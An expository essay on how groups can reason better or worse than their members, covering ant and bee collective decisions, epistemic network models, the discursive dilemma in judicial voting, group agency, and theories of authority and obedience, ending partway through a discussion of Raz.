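*How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* (Robinson, Feinerman and Franks, 2014) tested whether a colony needs any of its ants to compare sites. The researchers fixed a radio tag to every worker in six colonies and offered each colony a dark nest and a less attractive bright one. The tags operated a door to each nest. In the first trial, any ant could enter either nest. In the second, an ant that had entered one nest could not enter the other until the colony had reached a quorum.

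The colonies took a median of 38 minutes to start carrying nestmates in each trial. When the nests were far apart, all three colonies chose the dark nest both times. When the nests were close together, all three colonies with free access split between them, but only two of the three without it did.

Ants that had seen the bright nest and could not get into the dark one kept searching, making about 4.3 further visits on average, compared with 2.3 for ants that were free to switch. They behaved as if each had her own standard for a nest and the bright one did not meet it. The experiment was small, though, and the doors prevented something few ants did anyway, since only 13 ants across all six colonies were recorded visiting both nests even with free access.

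Even a fixed standard can be enough for a good collective choice, provided that members have different standards. Suppose each member accepts any option whose quality is above her own threshold and rejects anything below it. Let F(q) be the share of members whose thresholds are below quality q. If two options have qualities α and β, and β is the better, then β wins more acceptances by a margin of

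F(β) − F(α)

This is the share of members whose thresholds lie between the two options. Everyone else either accepts both or rejects both. If all members had the same threshold, the group could tell the options apart only when that threshold fell between them.

Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, looked for this mechanism in six colonies of the ant *Myrmica kotokui*. They first offered each worker, alone, sugar solutions of 3.5 and 4 per cent. Of 336 workers, 307 responded the same way on three occasions: 104 drank both solutions, 84 drank neither, and 119, those with intermediate thresholds, drank only the stronger one. When the colonies later had access to both solutions, 90 workers drank the stronger and 40 the weaker, and more drank the stronger in every colony. Similar numbers of ants had arrived at each solution, so the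 difference came from the workers with intermediate thresholds.

The colony preferred the better of the two solutions without any worker having to rank them. This is good evidence that members need not be rational, if rationality includes having consistent preferences. It is not a reason to want members who reason badly, because a worker able to rank the solutions correctly would only have increased the majority. The test was also easier than moving to a new nest, because the experiment counted drinks over 15 minutes and did not require the colony to commit to one solution.

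### When the colony does worse

*Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult* (Sasaki, Granovskiy and Mann, 2013) compared how well colonies and lone ants chose the darker of two nests, one kept in constant darkness and the other adjustable in brightness. Colonies were more likely than lone ants to choose correctly when the nests were nearly alike, but lone ants did better when the difference was large. According to *Madness of Crowds* (Yong, 2013), lone ants were right 90 per cent of the time on the easiest choices, while colonies never exceeded 80 per cent.

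Recruitment explains both results. When sites are nearly alike, it turns a small difference in quality into a large difference in support, and one ant's mistake has little effect. But if several ants happen to find the poor site early, as in the example of the 20-minute head start, they may reach a quorum before the others have gathered support for the good one, perhaps without knowing that it exists. A lone ant visits both sites and easily notices a large difference. Colonies made mistakes on easy choices because their members compared the sites too little, which is evidence against the idea that a group does better when its members reason worse.

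Rationality also applies to how long a decision takes. A chooser should decide faster when two options are similar, because picking the worse one makes little difference. People tend to do the opposite, and *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* (2019) reports that lone ants do too. They took longer to move when two nests were similar than when they were less similar, whereas colonies took less time.

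This can happen without anything in the colony estimating what is at stake. The 2018 experiment by Sasaki and colleagues found that colonies decided faster with two nests available than with one, as if the nests were in a race and the colony accepted whichever finished first. The winning time in such a race is shorter, on average, than either nest's time alone. If each nest alone would take between one and three hours to win acceptance, with every time in that range equally likely, the average would be two hours, but the earlier of two such times would average one hour and 40 minutes. A race between two good nests would also finish sooner than one between a good nest and a poor one, which could explain the 2019 result. Deciding faster did not make colonies more accurate than lone ants in the 2018 experiment. Colonies chose the poor nest in about 18 per cent of trials and lone ants in about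 16 per cent.

Groups that rely on recruitment can't be consistent in every situation. In *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011) modelled choices in which support for an option attracts more support. They found that the strength of feedback that gives a group the best chance of picking the best option depends on the number of options. Adding another option can therefore change the group's preferences, even though its method usually works well. They give the example of a slime mould, a brainless organism whose preference between two foods changes when a worse one is available. They describe *Temnothorax* colonies as immune to such reversals only "in some situations".

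### How honeybees break a tie

A honeybee swarm searches for a home in much the same way, but its scouts use waggle dances instead of tandem runs. Few of them need to compare sites either. Robinson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave a swarm two nest boxes and removed every scout that had visited both, about 18 per cent of the total. The swarm still chose a box without delay. The boxes were equally good, so comparing them would not have helped much.

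When two nest sites are equally good, the scouts for each could go on recruiting at the same rate without either group winning. The American biologist Thomas Seeley and colleagues investigated this in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (2012). They offered swarms two identical nest boxes and marked the scouts at each with a different colour of paint. A bee gives a stop signal by butting a dancer with her head and making a short vibration. Dancers received these signals mainly from scouts that had visited the other box, and the signals led them to stop dancing.

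In the mathematical model of Seeley and colleagues, these signals break the tie. If *a* scouts support one site and *b* support the other, encounters between the two camps are proportional to *a* × *b*. Stop signals therefore cost each camp supporters at the same rate,

s × a × b

where *s* is the strength of the signalling. An equal loss is a larger share of the smaller camp. If the camps have 30 and 20 supporters and each loses three, the larger shrinks by 10 per cent and the smaller by 15 per cent. A small lead that arose by chance can then grow until one site wins.

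A stop signal carries no information about the quality of either site, so a dancer who abandons her site because of these signals is yielding to the number of scouts who support the other one. This does little harm when the sites are equally good, and when they aren't, the better site will usually have more supporters. Scouts have also inspected their sites before the signals begin to matter. So a swarm benefits from independent judgement while it collects evidence, but could become stuck if scouts never gave way.

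### Ants and people with a load to move

Ants and bees looking for a nest can visit different sites and change their minds later. Moving a heavy object allows less freedom, because everybody holding it has to go in the same direction. In *Comparing Cooperative Geometric Puzzle Solving in Ants versus Humans* (2024), Dreyer and colleagues gave ants and people the same puzzle, a T-shaped load that has to be manoeuvred through two narrow openings with the right series of turns. They built small versions for ants and large ones for people, and tested individuals as well as groups. The largest human group had 26 members.

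People held the load by handles placed to match where ants would grip it. In some trials they were not allowed to speak or gesture, and in some they also wore masks and sunglasses so they couldn't read one another's faces.

Large groups of ants did much better than single ants, although no ant could grasp the whole puzzle. Ants pulling together tend to keep moving the same way for a while, which works as a short-term memory for the group. People did better than ants on average because they can see the load's shape and rule out many moves. But human groups did not gain from size as the ants did, and groups that could not communicate did worse. Their members fell back on the most obvious moves because those were easiest to agree on without talking.

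Under the restrictions, a person could still work out a good route but could not explain it, and one person pulling the right way could not overcome 25 others. The group acted on the plan that was easiest to guess. Limiting communication can therefore waste members' judgement even if it leaves that judgement independent, at least when members have to act together from the start.

### Researchers who agree too soon

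Researchers can usually pursue different ideas at the same time, so limited communication might be less harmful to them. Some philosophers think it can even help. Conor Mayo-Wilson, Kevin Zollman and David Danks argue in *The Independence Thesis* (2011) that rational individuals can form an irrational group, and that irrational individuals can form a rational one. They prove this for several definitions of rationality, using problems in which researchers repeatedly choose between options and learn only about the options they try. A method that would lead a lone researcher to the best option can fail when a whole group uses it, and researchers who would each fail alone can succeed together.

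Suppose, for example, that all doctors know an old treatment cures 50 per cent of patients. A new one cures 60 per cent, but nobody knows this yet. The only evidence is a small trial in which it cured six of ten patients. Ten doctors each use whichever treatment currently looks better, so each starts by giving the new one to ten patients.

If the doctors share their results, they soon have evidence from 110 patients. They will abandon the new treatment if its overall cure rate falls below half, which happens if it cures 48 or fewer of the hundred new patients. The probability of this is about 1 per cent. But if it happens, all ten doctors abandon the treatment, no new evidence about it arrives, and they never discover their mistake.

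If the doctors keep their results to themselves, each is more likely to go wrong. A doctor who knows only about the trial and her own ten patients will abandon the new treatment if it cures three or fewer of them, and the chance of that is about 5.5 per cent. The chance that at least one of the ten doctors abandons it after the first round is 43 per cent, and the chance that all ten do is less than one in a trillion. Some doctors will almost certainly still be using the better treatment, and their results can correct the others if the doctors eventually start sharing.

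When a group shares everything, a stubborn doctor can protect it from an unlucky first round. Suppose the new treatment cures 48 of the hundred patients in that round, bringing the total to 54 cures in 110. This is just under half, so nine doctors return to the old treatment, but the tenth is sure that he was right and keeps using the new one. If six of his next ten patients recover, and then six of the ten after that, the total becomes 66 cures in 130. This is just over half, so his colleagues come back to the new treatment.

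This example is the best support for the claim that members must not be rational, but it supports only a weak form of that claim. The group needs one stubborn doctor, and it needs the other nine to follow the evidence, or they would never return to the new treatment. His persistence would also have harmed his patients if the new treatment had really been inferior. The example also assumes that a rational doctor considers only which treatment looks better for the next patient. A doctor who thought further ahead might sensibly keep testing a treatment that looked slightly worse, even if this seemed stubborn, because the information could help many later patients.

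Zollman had used a similar model in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). A comment on Wei Dai's forum post *Individual vs. Group Epistemic Rationality* summarises his real-world example, stomach ulcers. A reasonably thorough study had concluded that bacteria were not the cause. Researchers then had little to gain from checking a conclusion that seemed very probably right, and for decades many patients suffered from ulcers that antibiotics could have cured. In Zollman's model, either limited communication or strong initial convictions could keep a neglected idea under consideration, but the two together could delay agreement for too long.

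Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor questioned how often this happens. For *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), they ran the same kind of model with a wider range of numbers. Limited communication helped only when the problem was hard, with few researchers, little evidence from each, and options of nearly equal quality. The doctors' example also depends on the numbers chosen. If the new treatment cured 70 per cent of patients instead of 60, the chance of the whole group abandoning it after the first round would fall from about one in a hundred to about four in a million.

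This objection weakens the practical advice to keep researchers apart, but it doesn't refute the logical point that individual and group rationality can differ, since one case is enough to prove that. The advice holds only in a narrow range of conditions, and few people could tell in advance whether their own field met them, because they would need to know how much better the best option was before they had found it.

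Experiments with people also suggest that the right amount of communication depends on the problem. *Mandevillian intelligence* (Smart, 2017) describes one by Mason and colleagues (2008) in which people guessed numbers between 0 and 100 and received scores based on a hidden rule. They could also see the guesses and scores of their neighbours in a network. When the scores rose to a single peak, groups did best in networks that spread information quickly. When there were several peaks, groups found the highest one soonest in a network with an intermediate amount of contact. When the best answer was a narrow spike that was easy to miss, groups did best in the slowest network, because members had more time to find the spike before everyone settled on a good but inferior answer.

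Independence is therefore most useful early on, and on problems where an early success can mislead. Smart and colleagues found in a 2010 simulation that groups searched better if they began with few links between members and gradually added others than if the links stayed the same.

Independence also matters for a simpler, statistical reason. Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity and their individual errors have variance σ², a measure of how widely they are spread. If the errors are unrelated, the variance of the group's average is σ²/n, as Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence*, set out. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance is instead

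σ²/n + ρσ²(1 − 1/n)

If each member's estimate has an error with variance σ², and any two members' errors have a positive correlation ρ, the variance of the group's average estimate never falls below ρσ², however large the group becomes. With a correlation of 0.2, the average of a hundred people's estimates is about as accurate as the average of five whose errors are unrelated. Copying makes errors more alike, so people who conform to a majority can deprive the group of information even when they have good reason to trust one another.

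### Could rational members do the same job?

Smart calls it "mandevillian intelligence" when individual faults in reasoning help a group to reason well. The name comes from Bernard Mandeville, whose poem *The Grumbling Hive* (1705) describes a society of bees that prospers because of its members' vices. Smart's examples include dogmatism, hoarding information and making mistakes when copying. In a simulation by Lazer and Friedman (2007), groups whose members often copied one another's solutions inaccurately did better in the long run, because the mistakes led them to try solutions nobody had tried.

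Smart does not claim that a group needs such faults to be intelligent. He points out that other arrangements could have the same effect, such as security rules or limits on access that slow the flow of information. A research institute could get the benefit of dogmatism without having dogmatic members if two teams worked separately for a year and then compared their results.

In his post, Wei Dai makes a more direct case for individual error. He imagines 100 rational people who all think an idea is 99 per cent likely to be true. Any of them could spend $1 to find the flaw, if there is one, and knowing about it would be worth $10 to each person. Since the chance of a flaw is 1 per cent, the search is worth $10 to the group but only 10 cents to the searcher, so nobody has a personal reason to begin. A member who mistakenly thinks the idea is only 80 per cent likely to be true expects the search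 to be worth $2 and does the work.

Several commenters on *Individual vs. Group Epistemic Rationality* replied that rational members could take turns, or each roll a die and search if a certain number came up. Dai had assumed that the group couldn't easily organise itself. Rolling a die takes very little organisation, but members must be willing to search when their number comes up, even though the effort outweighs their own gain. The doubter's mistake makes up for their unwillingness. The group lacks a way to stop its members from free-riding, and if it had one, it would not need anybody to be wrong.

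Another of Dai's arguments applies even to people who care only about the common good. People are worse at spotting flaws in an argument when they believe its conclusion, so someone who is too sceptical may be a better critic than someone whose confidence is exactly right. One reader suggested setting up institutions that let sceptics look for flaws without their scepticism affecting anything else, and Dai compared this to a court that divides the work between prosecutor, defence and judge. A defence lawyer can search hard for weaknesses in the prosecution's case while privately thinking that her client is guilty, but she may still miss some that a lawyer who believed in the client would have found.

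## When a consistent group must overrule its members

Two lawyers can divide the work of arguing a case, but someone still has to decide it, and in many courts several judges do so by voting. The majority's answers to related questions can contradict each other even if each judge's own answers are consistent.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem, and the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, use one of their examples. A plaintiff says that the defendant broke a contract. By law the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and his conduct would breach a contract of that kind (q). Three judges vote as follows:

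| | Valid contract (p)? | Breach (q)? | Liable (p and q)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority holds that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that he is not liable. No judge believes all of this. Judges 1 and 3 form the majority that finds a contract, judges 2 and 3 form the majority that finds a breach, and only judge 3 belongs to both. The same thing can happen in any group where each premise has a majority but only a minority accepts all of them.

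Majority voting can also produce inconsistent judgements when either of two reasons would be enough for a conclusion. Suppose a prisoner should get a retrial if the first court used inadmissible evidence or if he was forced to confess. One judge accepts only the first ground, another only the second, and the third neither. A majority then favours a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground.

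Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit call it the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in an appointments committee or a political party as easily as in a court, and because it gives the group a hard choice. The group can let its members' votes settle every question or guarantee that its answers are consistent, but it can't do both.

### Why other voting rules fail too

List and Pettit prove that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. Their theorem covers yes-or-no judgements, not degrees of confidence. It applies to a group of at least two members who judge a list of propositions that includes at least p, q, "p and q", and the denial of "p and q". Each member's judgements are complete (she accepts every proposition or its denial), consistent (she never accepts both) and deductively closed (she accepts any proposition on the list that follows from others she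 accepts). A voting rule should combine the members' judgements into a collective set that meets the same three conditions.

List and Pettit place three conditions on the rule. Universal domain means the rule must work for every combination of opinions that such members could hold. Anonymity means the result doesn't depend on which member holds which opinions. Systematicity means the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question. For example, if two votes out of three are enough to accept p, they are also enough to accept the denial of "p and q".

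According to the theorem, no rule can satisfy all three conditions and always produce a complete, consistent and deductively closed result. The contract case contains most of the proof. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that whether the court accepts a proposition depends only on how many judges support it. Two judges accept p, two accept q, and two deny "p and q", so the court must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has not denied "p and q", so completeness requires it to accept "p and q". Deductive closure then requires it to accept p, which it has not done.

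For a larger odd-numbered group, we can add members in pairs, one who accepts both p and q, and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so the numbers stay equal and the argument still works. An even-numbered group can split equally over "p and q", and then it must accept either both that proposition and its denial, or neither.

Majority voting satisfies the three conditions, so it must give an irrational result for some combinations of opinions. Requiring a two-thirds majority or unanimity doesn't help, because those rules also satisfy the conditions.

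Systematicity is the easiest condition to doubt, and List and Pettit admit that it is demanding. It requires the court to decide liability as a separate question, although all three judges agree that liability depends on the answers to the other two questions. No judge would treat her own opinions that way. A court can reasonably drop the condition, but some of its answers may then go against the majority of its judges.

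### What each way out costs

The judges could vote on the premises and deduce the verdict from the results. The court would then find the defendant liable although two of its three judges think he is not. This procedure gives judges a reason to misreport their opinions. Judge 1 believes there was a contract, but if she votes that there wasn't, the court will find the defendant not liable, as she thinks it should. The group also has to agree on which questions are the premises. List and Pettit point out that people may disagree about this, since one member may infer the conclusion from the premises while another is so sure the conclusion is false that she would rather give up a premise.

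The judges could instead vote only on liability. The court would then find the defendant not liable, as most of the judges believe, but it could not explain why, because most believe there was a contract and most believe there was a breach. The usual advice to deliberate before voting doesn't settle which method to use. Pettit, in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, notes that members could debate the premises and then vote on the conclusion, or vote on the premises and let those votes decide the conclusion.

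The two methods also produce errors at different rates. Suppose each judge has a 70 per cent chance of being right about each premise, and their errors are independent. If the defendant is liable, the court finds him liable 61 per cent of the time when it votes on the premises and slightly less than half the time when it votes on the conclusion. If there was a contract but no breach, the court wrongly finds him liable 17 per cent of the time when it votes on the premises and 11 per cent when it votes on the conclusion. A court that worried most about wrongly finding defendants liable might therefore prefer to vote on the conclusion, even though it would then give no reasons for its decision.

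A group that makes its decisions over months or years can give priority to the earlier ones. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines a political party that decides in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on other things. If we assume that it must balance the budget, its three members could each hold a consistent view:

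| | Raise taxes? | Spend more on defence? | Spend more on other things? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | No | Yes | No, spend less |
| Member B | No | No, spend less | Yes |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

The decisions of March and June commit the party to cutting other spending, which only A wants. If the party had voted on taxes and other spending first, it would have had to cut defence, and B would have got his whole programme. If it had voted on the two kinds of spending first, it would have had to raise taxes, as C wants. In each case two of the three members oppose the last decision, so whoever sets the order of the votes in effect chooses the programme. The party could also reverse an earlier decision, but it would lose some credibility.

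List and Pettit consider several other solutions. The group could let one person's judgements count as its own, which is close to Hobbes's remedy. This guarantees consistency, but it can waste what the other members know. In a milder version, an official steps in only when the votes conflict, and members can appeal.

The group could also demand a very large majority. If it votes on k propositions and accepts only those supported by more than (k − 1)/k of its members, its answers will never conflict. Fewer than 1/k of the members disagree with each accepted proposition, so even if each dissenter rejects only one, together they make up less than the whole group. At least one member must therefore agree with everything the group has accepted, and her views are consistent. The drawback is that the group may leave propositions undecided. A court of three voting on three propositions would have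 to be unanimous, and the judges in the contract case don't all agree on any of the three, so the court would decide nothing.

Finally, majority voting works if the members, even when they disagree, can stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is to one side of everyone who says no. If their number is odd, the majority agrees with the person in the middle on every question, and her views are consistent. The three judges in the contract case can't form such a line. Judge 2, the only one to deny the contract, would have to stand at one end, and judge 1, the only one to deny the breach, at the other. That would put judge 3, the only one who thinks the defendant liable, between two judges who don't.

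Discussion might bring members' opinions into line, though List and Pettit note some doubt about how well it does so. Intimidation might do it too. The group curbs its members' judgement if it makes them converge by punishing dissent, but not if they converge because they have heard each other's evidence. This is the only one of these solutions that depends on what the members think, since the others leave members' opinions alone and limit their effect.

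### A view that nobody in the group holds

Most groups don't reason from agreed premises as a court does. The members of a club may all vote to buy a minibus for different reasons. Pettit argues that such groups will still face the dilemma, because a group with a purpose has to make judgements about how to pursue it and publicly commit itself to them. Sooner or later, its past judgements will imply an answer to some new question, and most members may disagree with that answer.

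If the group leaves the contradiction unresolved, some of its actions will work against others, and neither its members nor outsiders will believe in its purpose. If it always revises the earlier decision, nobody will take its commitments seriously. Pettit concludes that to keep its commitments, a group must sometimes hold a view most of its members reject.

A group may even hold a view that all its members reject. Pettit imagines three workers who own a company and are considering giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do this only if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker rejects a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition has a majority of two to one. If they vote on each condition separately and let the results settle the decision,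 their chairperson can announce that the company intends to give up the rise when no worker yet intends to do so. The workers will form that intention afterwards, because of what the company has decided.

Pettit considers such a group an agent in its own right, and even a person in the limited sense that it can make promises and be held to them. Members of the public, by contrast, may tell pollsters that they want lower taxes and more spending on everything, but we can't blame the public for the inconsistency because it has no procedure for keeping its opinions consistent. Pettit does not believe in a collective consciousness. The company's view can change only if its members' opinions or their procedure change, and he describes group persons as "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic".

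Pettit probably exaggerates how much consistency groups need. He says that a party with contradictory policies would be a laughing stock, but parties promise lower taxes and higher spending and still win elections. He accepts that groups can be somewhat inconsistent and can reverse some earlier decisions. So a group must overrule most of its members only when their opinions conflict in the way described and the group is unwilling either to contradict itself or to reverse an earlier decision. A group that lasts for decades will probably face this at some point.

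Unlike Hobbes's subjects, the workers in Pettit's example submit to the result of a procedure that requires each of them to judge the danger, the guard and the loss of pay for himself. If they stopped thinking about these questions, the company would have nothing from which to form a view. A group's values can also differ from those of its members.

### Rovane's group persons

Pettit thinks the members of such a group remain whole persons who decide when to act on its behalf. In *The Bounds of Agency*, the American philosopher Carol Rovane (1997) makes the stronger claim that several human beings can form one person and that one human being can contain several persons.

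Bayne's review of *The Bounds of Agency* (2000) explains that Rovane thinks a person is a set of thoughts and intentions unified by a commitment to rationality, rather than an animal of a certain species or a stream of consciousness. I ought to remove the contradictions among my own beliefs and rank my own preferences, but I have no such duty to reconcile my beliefs with yours. If several people commit themselves to reasoning together from a single point of view, they become a group person.

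Rovane (2014), in *Group Agency and Individualism*, illustrates this with her philosophy department at Columbia University, which had to revise its doctoral requirements. Some colleagues wanted a serious logic requirement, some one or two foreign languages, and some various examinations. Voting on each requirement separately could have produced an incoherent degree. Even if the department had voted on complete programmes, it could have told students only that most staff had voted for this one, for various reasons.

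Instead, the department pooled everything that anyone considered relevant and tried to work out what it supported as a whole. Rovane wanted no standard requirements except the dissertation, but she had to set that view aside and help weigh questions she would have ignored if the decision had been hers, such as how proficient a student would need to become for a language requirement to be worth the time.

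Rovane concludes that those thoughts occurred in her brain but belonged to the department's point of view, not hers. She means literally that this left her with a point of view somewhat smaller than a whole human being's. When a group becomes rationally unified, each member's own life becomes less unified, because she now has thoughts that she need not reconcile with the rest of what she thinks.

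Her other example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. General Groves wanted to isolate the teams of scientists from one another for security, but Robert Oppenheimer insisted that they share their results. According to Rovane, he also told them not to form conclusions before joint meetings and then try to persuade their colleagues of them.

That instruction to the scientists to postpone their conclusions comes closer than any voting rule to curbing individual judgement. They still brought their own findings, so the group kept the independent evidence that makes many minds better than one. But it lost a check on its reasoning, because nobody would arrive with an answer they had worked out separately to compare with the group's.

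Bayne objects that Rovane's definition is circular. On this definition, a thought is mine if I ought to take it into account when I deliberate, but I can't know which thoughts those are unless I already know which ones are mine. Rovane suggests a partial answer in a later paper. A shared project gives people a reason to consider certain things together, and by doing so they create a new point of view.

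But someone has to take up the project first. Rovane says she can sensibly lend her thoughts to the department because she believes it is better for the department to exist, and better for it to reason than to vote or obey one of its members. These look like the reasons of a whole person deciding how to spend part of her time, and Pettit would describe them that way. He gives human beings priority over groups because people mostly control which groups they join and leave, and because when Jones contributes to a group, others congratulate Jones, not a part of him.

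Thalos and Andreou (2009) take a less drastic view in *Of Human Bonding*. They argue that bonds between people can create a larger agent, and that its members may still be agents themselves.

Rovane's method also becomes harder to use as a group grows. The members of a department can agree on every relevant consideration and still disagree about how much each one matters. They would then need a vote or a chairperson with the power to decide, and the discursive dilemma could return. Rovane does not offer this as a realistic model for very large groups or most political decisions. Her account is therefore better evidence that a dozen colleagues can reason as one than that a city can.

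In another forum post, Wei Dai suggests that rationality is almost a defining characteristic of individuality. He asks what would make people individuals, instead of interchangeable parts of one entity like the Borg in *Star Trek*, if they always acted for the good of their group. Rovane also uses rational unity to decide what counts as one agent, but she thinks it can occur at several levels. A reader of Dai's post similarly observes that a human being consists of subsystems with different aims, so there may be no single level at which individuality exists.

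Dai's remark mainly concerns conflicts of interest. He judges groups by Pareto efficiency, which a group achieves when nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off. His examples of individually rational behaviour include cheating on taxes and bargaining so hard that a good deal falls through. People with exactly the same aims would have no reason to do such things to one another. They would still not be interchangeable, because they could have different evidence and reach different conclusions, like the doctors in the earlier example.

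### The judge who thinks the ruling is wrong

Suppose the court in the contract case decided by premises and found the defendant liable. Judge 2 had voted that the agreement was not a valid contract. A year later she sits alone in a case between two other people who signed an identical agreement, and the earlier ruling binds her. She still thinks that ruling was wrong, but she applies it and orders the new defendant to pay.

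She has given up only the freedom to act alone on her conclusion about the agreement. She still holds that conclusion, can defend it in a lecture, and can vote the same way if her court ever reconsiders the question.

Pettit and Rovane can both explain why the judge isn't contradicting herself. On Pettit's account, she is one person who believes the agreement was invalid and has decided, as a judge, to treat it as valid. On Rovane's account, the reasoning that leads from the earlier ruling to the order belongs to the court, and the judge disagrees with it as she might with a colleague. The court's point of view and her own don't have to be consistent.

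Their accounts differ if the judge considers resigning. She has to weigh the injustice to this defendant against the value of courts that follow their own rulings, and it is natural to think that one person is weighing both. Rovane could reply that the judge is deciding only whether to go on cooperating with another agent. But that would mean the order to pay was the court's act and not hers, which may not persuade the defendant who watches her sign it.

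Rovane has a better point about responsibility. She observes that when members leave for reasons of conscience, as some scientists left the Manhattan Project, the group can usually carry on acting badly without them. If we hold only the members responsible, we overlook the group that made the decision. We can accept this and still agree with Pettit that each member remains one person.

This suggests a general reply to Hobbes. Members can keep their private beliefs and accept the group's view when they act in their role. Whether they have good reason to do so is a question about authority, on which the legal philosopher Joseph Raz has an influential theory. Even if they do, the reply fails for roles in which the group demands belief as well as conduct, as Ignatius did of the Jesuits.

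The reply is also harder to defend when the role requires new judgements. Judge 2 can easily apply the ruling to an identical agreement, but the next one may be worded slightly differently. To decide whether the ruling covers it, she has to ask what made the first agreement valid, though she thinks it was not. She can reason from a premise she rejects, as a mathematician can work out the consequences of a false assumption. But where the ruling's reasons give no guidance, she must either guess how someone who accepted the ruling would decide or let her own opinion influence her. If the court had voted only on liability, she would have had no reasons to work from.

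Finally, some roles take up nearly all of a person's life. Outside court, a judge can still use her opinion of the ruling in an article or an argument with friends. Rovane mentions military service as a form of membership that demands much more than a philosophy department does. A soldier who can seldom act on his own view of an order, or even mention it, may gradually stop forming such views. His commanders would then have curbed his judgement, even if they meant to control only his actions.

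## Obeying an authority against one's own judgement

Suppose a colonel orders a lieutenant to attack a village at dawn along the valley road. The lieutenant has seen the ground and thinks the attack should go over the ridge. If he takes the road anyway, he acts against his own judgement, like the judge who applied a ruling she thought wrong. Whether he could have a good reason to do this depends partly on what it means to obey.

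### Wolff's argument against obedience

In *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, an extract from *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), the American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff defines authority as the right to command and to be obeyed. A robber with a gun has power over his victim but no authority, because he has no right to the wallet. Authority also differs from persuasion. Obeying someone means doing what he says because he says it. If a command merely makes me notice something I ought to do anyway, and I do it for that reason, I am not obeying.

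Wolff thinks that obeying an authority against one's own judgement conflicts with a duty everyone has. People can choose what to do and reason about their choices, so they are responsible for their actions and must try to find out what they ought to do. They may learn from others, but only by checking the reasoning themselves, as one mathematician checks another's proof. They may not take a moral conclusion on trust, as we take an explorer's report of a country we have never visited. Wolff calls people who live this way autonomous, meaning that they make the final decision about everything they do.

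If everyone has a continuing duty to be autonomous, nobody can also have a duty to do something just because the state commands it. Wolff concludes that no state has legitimate authority. A citizen may still have good reasons to comply with the state's laws, but they are the same kind of reasons a tourist has for complying with a foreign country's laws.

Someone who accepts this view would still often do as ordered. On a sinking ship, Wolff would follow the captain's instructions about the lifeboats, because confusion would be dangerous. He would do the same if an ordinary passenger had started giving orders and the others were following them. Wolff's lieutenant would therefore often take the valley road. He would decide for himself, but he would treat the order as a fact about his situation, because the other units will expect to find him where he was ordered to go.

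Wolff's argument is weaker when applied to experts. He says that a patient who accepts whatever treatment her doctor prescribes gives up her autonomy in matters of health. He admits that this can be reasonable, and even wonders whether doing otherwise is ever reasonable in a complex world. That is hard to reconcile with a duty to be as autonomous as possible. If it is sometimes reasonable to let a doctor decide, Wolff has to explain why it could never be reasonable to let a colonel decide.

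### Raz's answer

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". He answers with three theses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out.

According to the dependence thesis, an authority should base its orders on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. The lieutenant already has reason to take the village and to keep his men alive, so the colonel should decide by weighing those reasons.

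According to the normal justification thesis, the usual way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second would better comply with the reasons that apply to him by treating the first person's orders as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Authority can therefore vary by person and by subject. A colonel may have authority over a lieutenant but not over an experienced sergeant, or in tactics but not in medicine.

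According to the pre-emption thesis, a legitimate order replaces some of the subject's own reasons for and against the action instead of being weighed alongside them. If the colonel has already taken the steepness of the ridge into account, the lieutenant would count it twice by weighing it together with the order.

Raz uses the term "exclusionary reason" for a reason that sets other reasons aside. Moore (2023), in *Requiem for a Concept*, defines it as "a reason not to act for certain reasons". In his comparison of orders with requests, a friend's request gives me a new reason to do something, but I may still weigh the arguments on both sides. A legitimate order also stops me from acting on some of the reasons I already had. It need not exclude all of them. In the encyclopedia's example, a manager's instruction may override an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but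 not his objection that the assigned task is dangerous.

Some descriptions of Raz's theory make it sound more hostile to individual judgement. *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me* (Himma, 2007) describes the pre-emption thesis as the view that orders purport to replace the subject's judgements about what she should do. But by definition, an exclusionary reason restricts only what people act on, not what they conclude. Like the judge, the lieutenant can keep his conclusion and argue for it before dawn, as long as it doesn't determine which way he marches.

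### What the lieutenant should do

Wolff and Raz would often give the lieutenant the same advice. They disagree when he has considered everything, including the confusion that disobedience would cause, and still thinks the ridge is slightly better. Wolff says the lieutenant must go over the ridge, because he has decided that he ought to. Raz says the lieutenant should take the road if the colonel has authority.

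An example shows how Raz could be right. Suppose the lieutenant has disagreed with 100 of the colonel's orders, and the colonel was right about 70 of them. He would have made 70 mistakes by following his own judgement and only 30 by obeying, even though he thought he was right each time.

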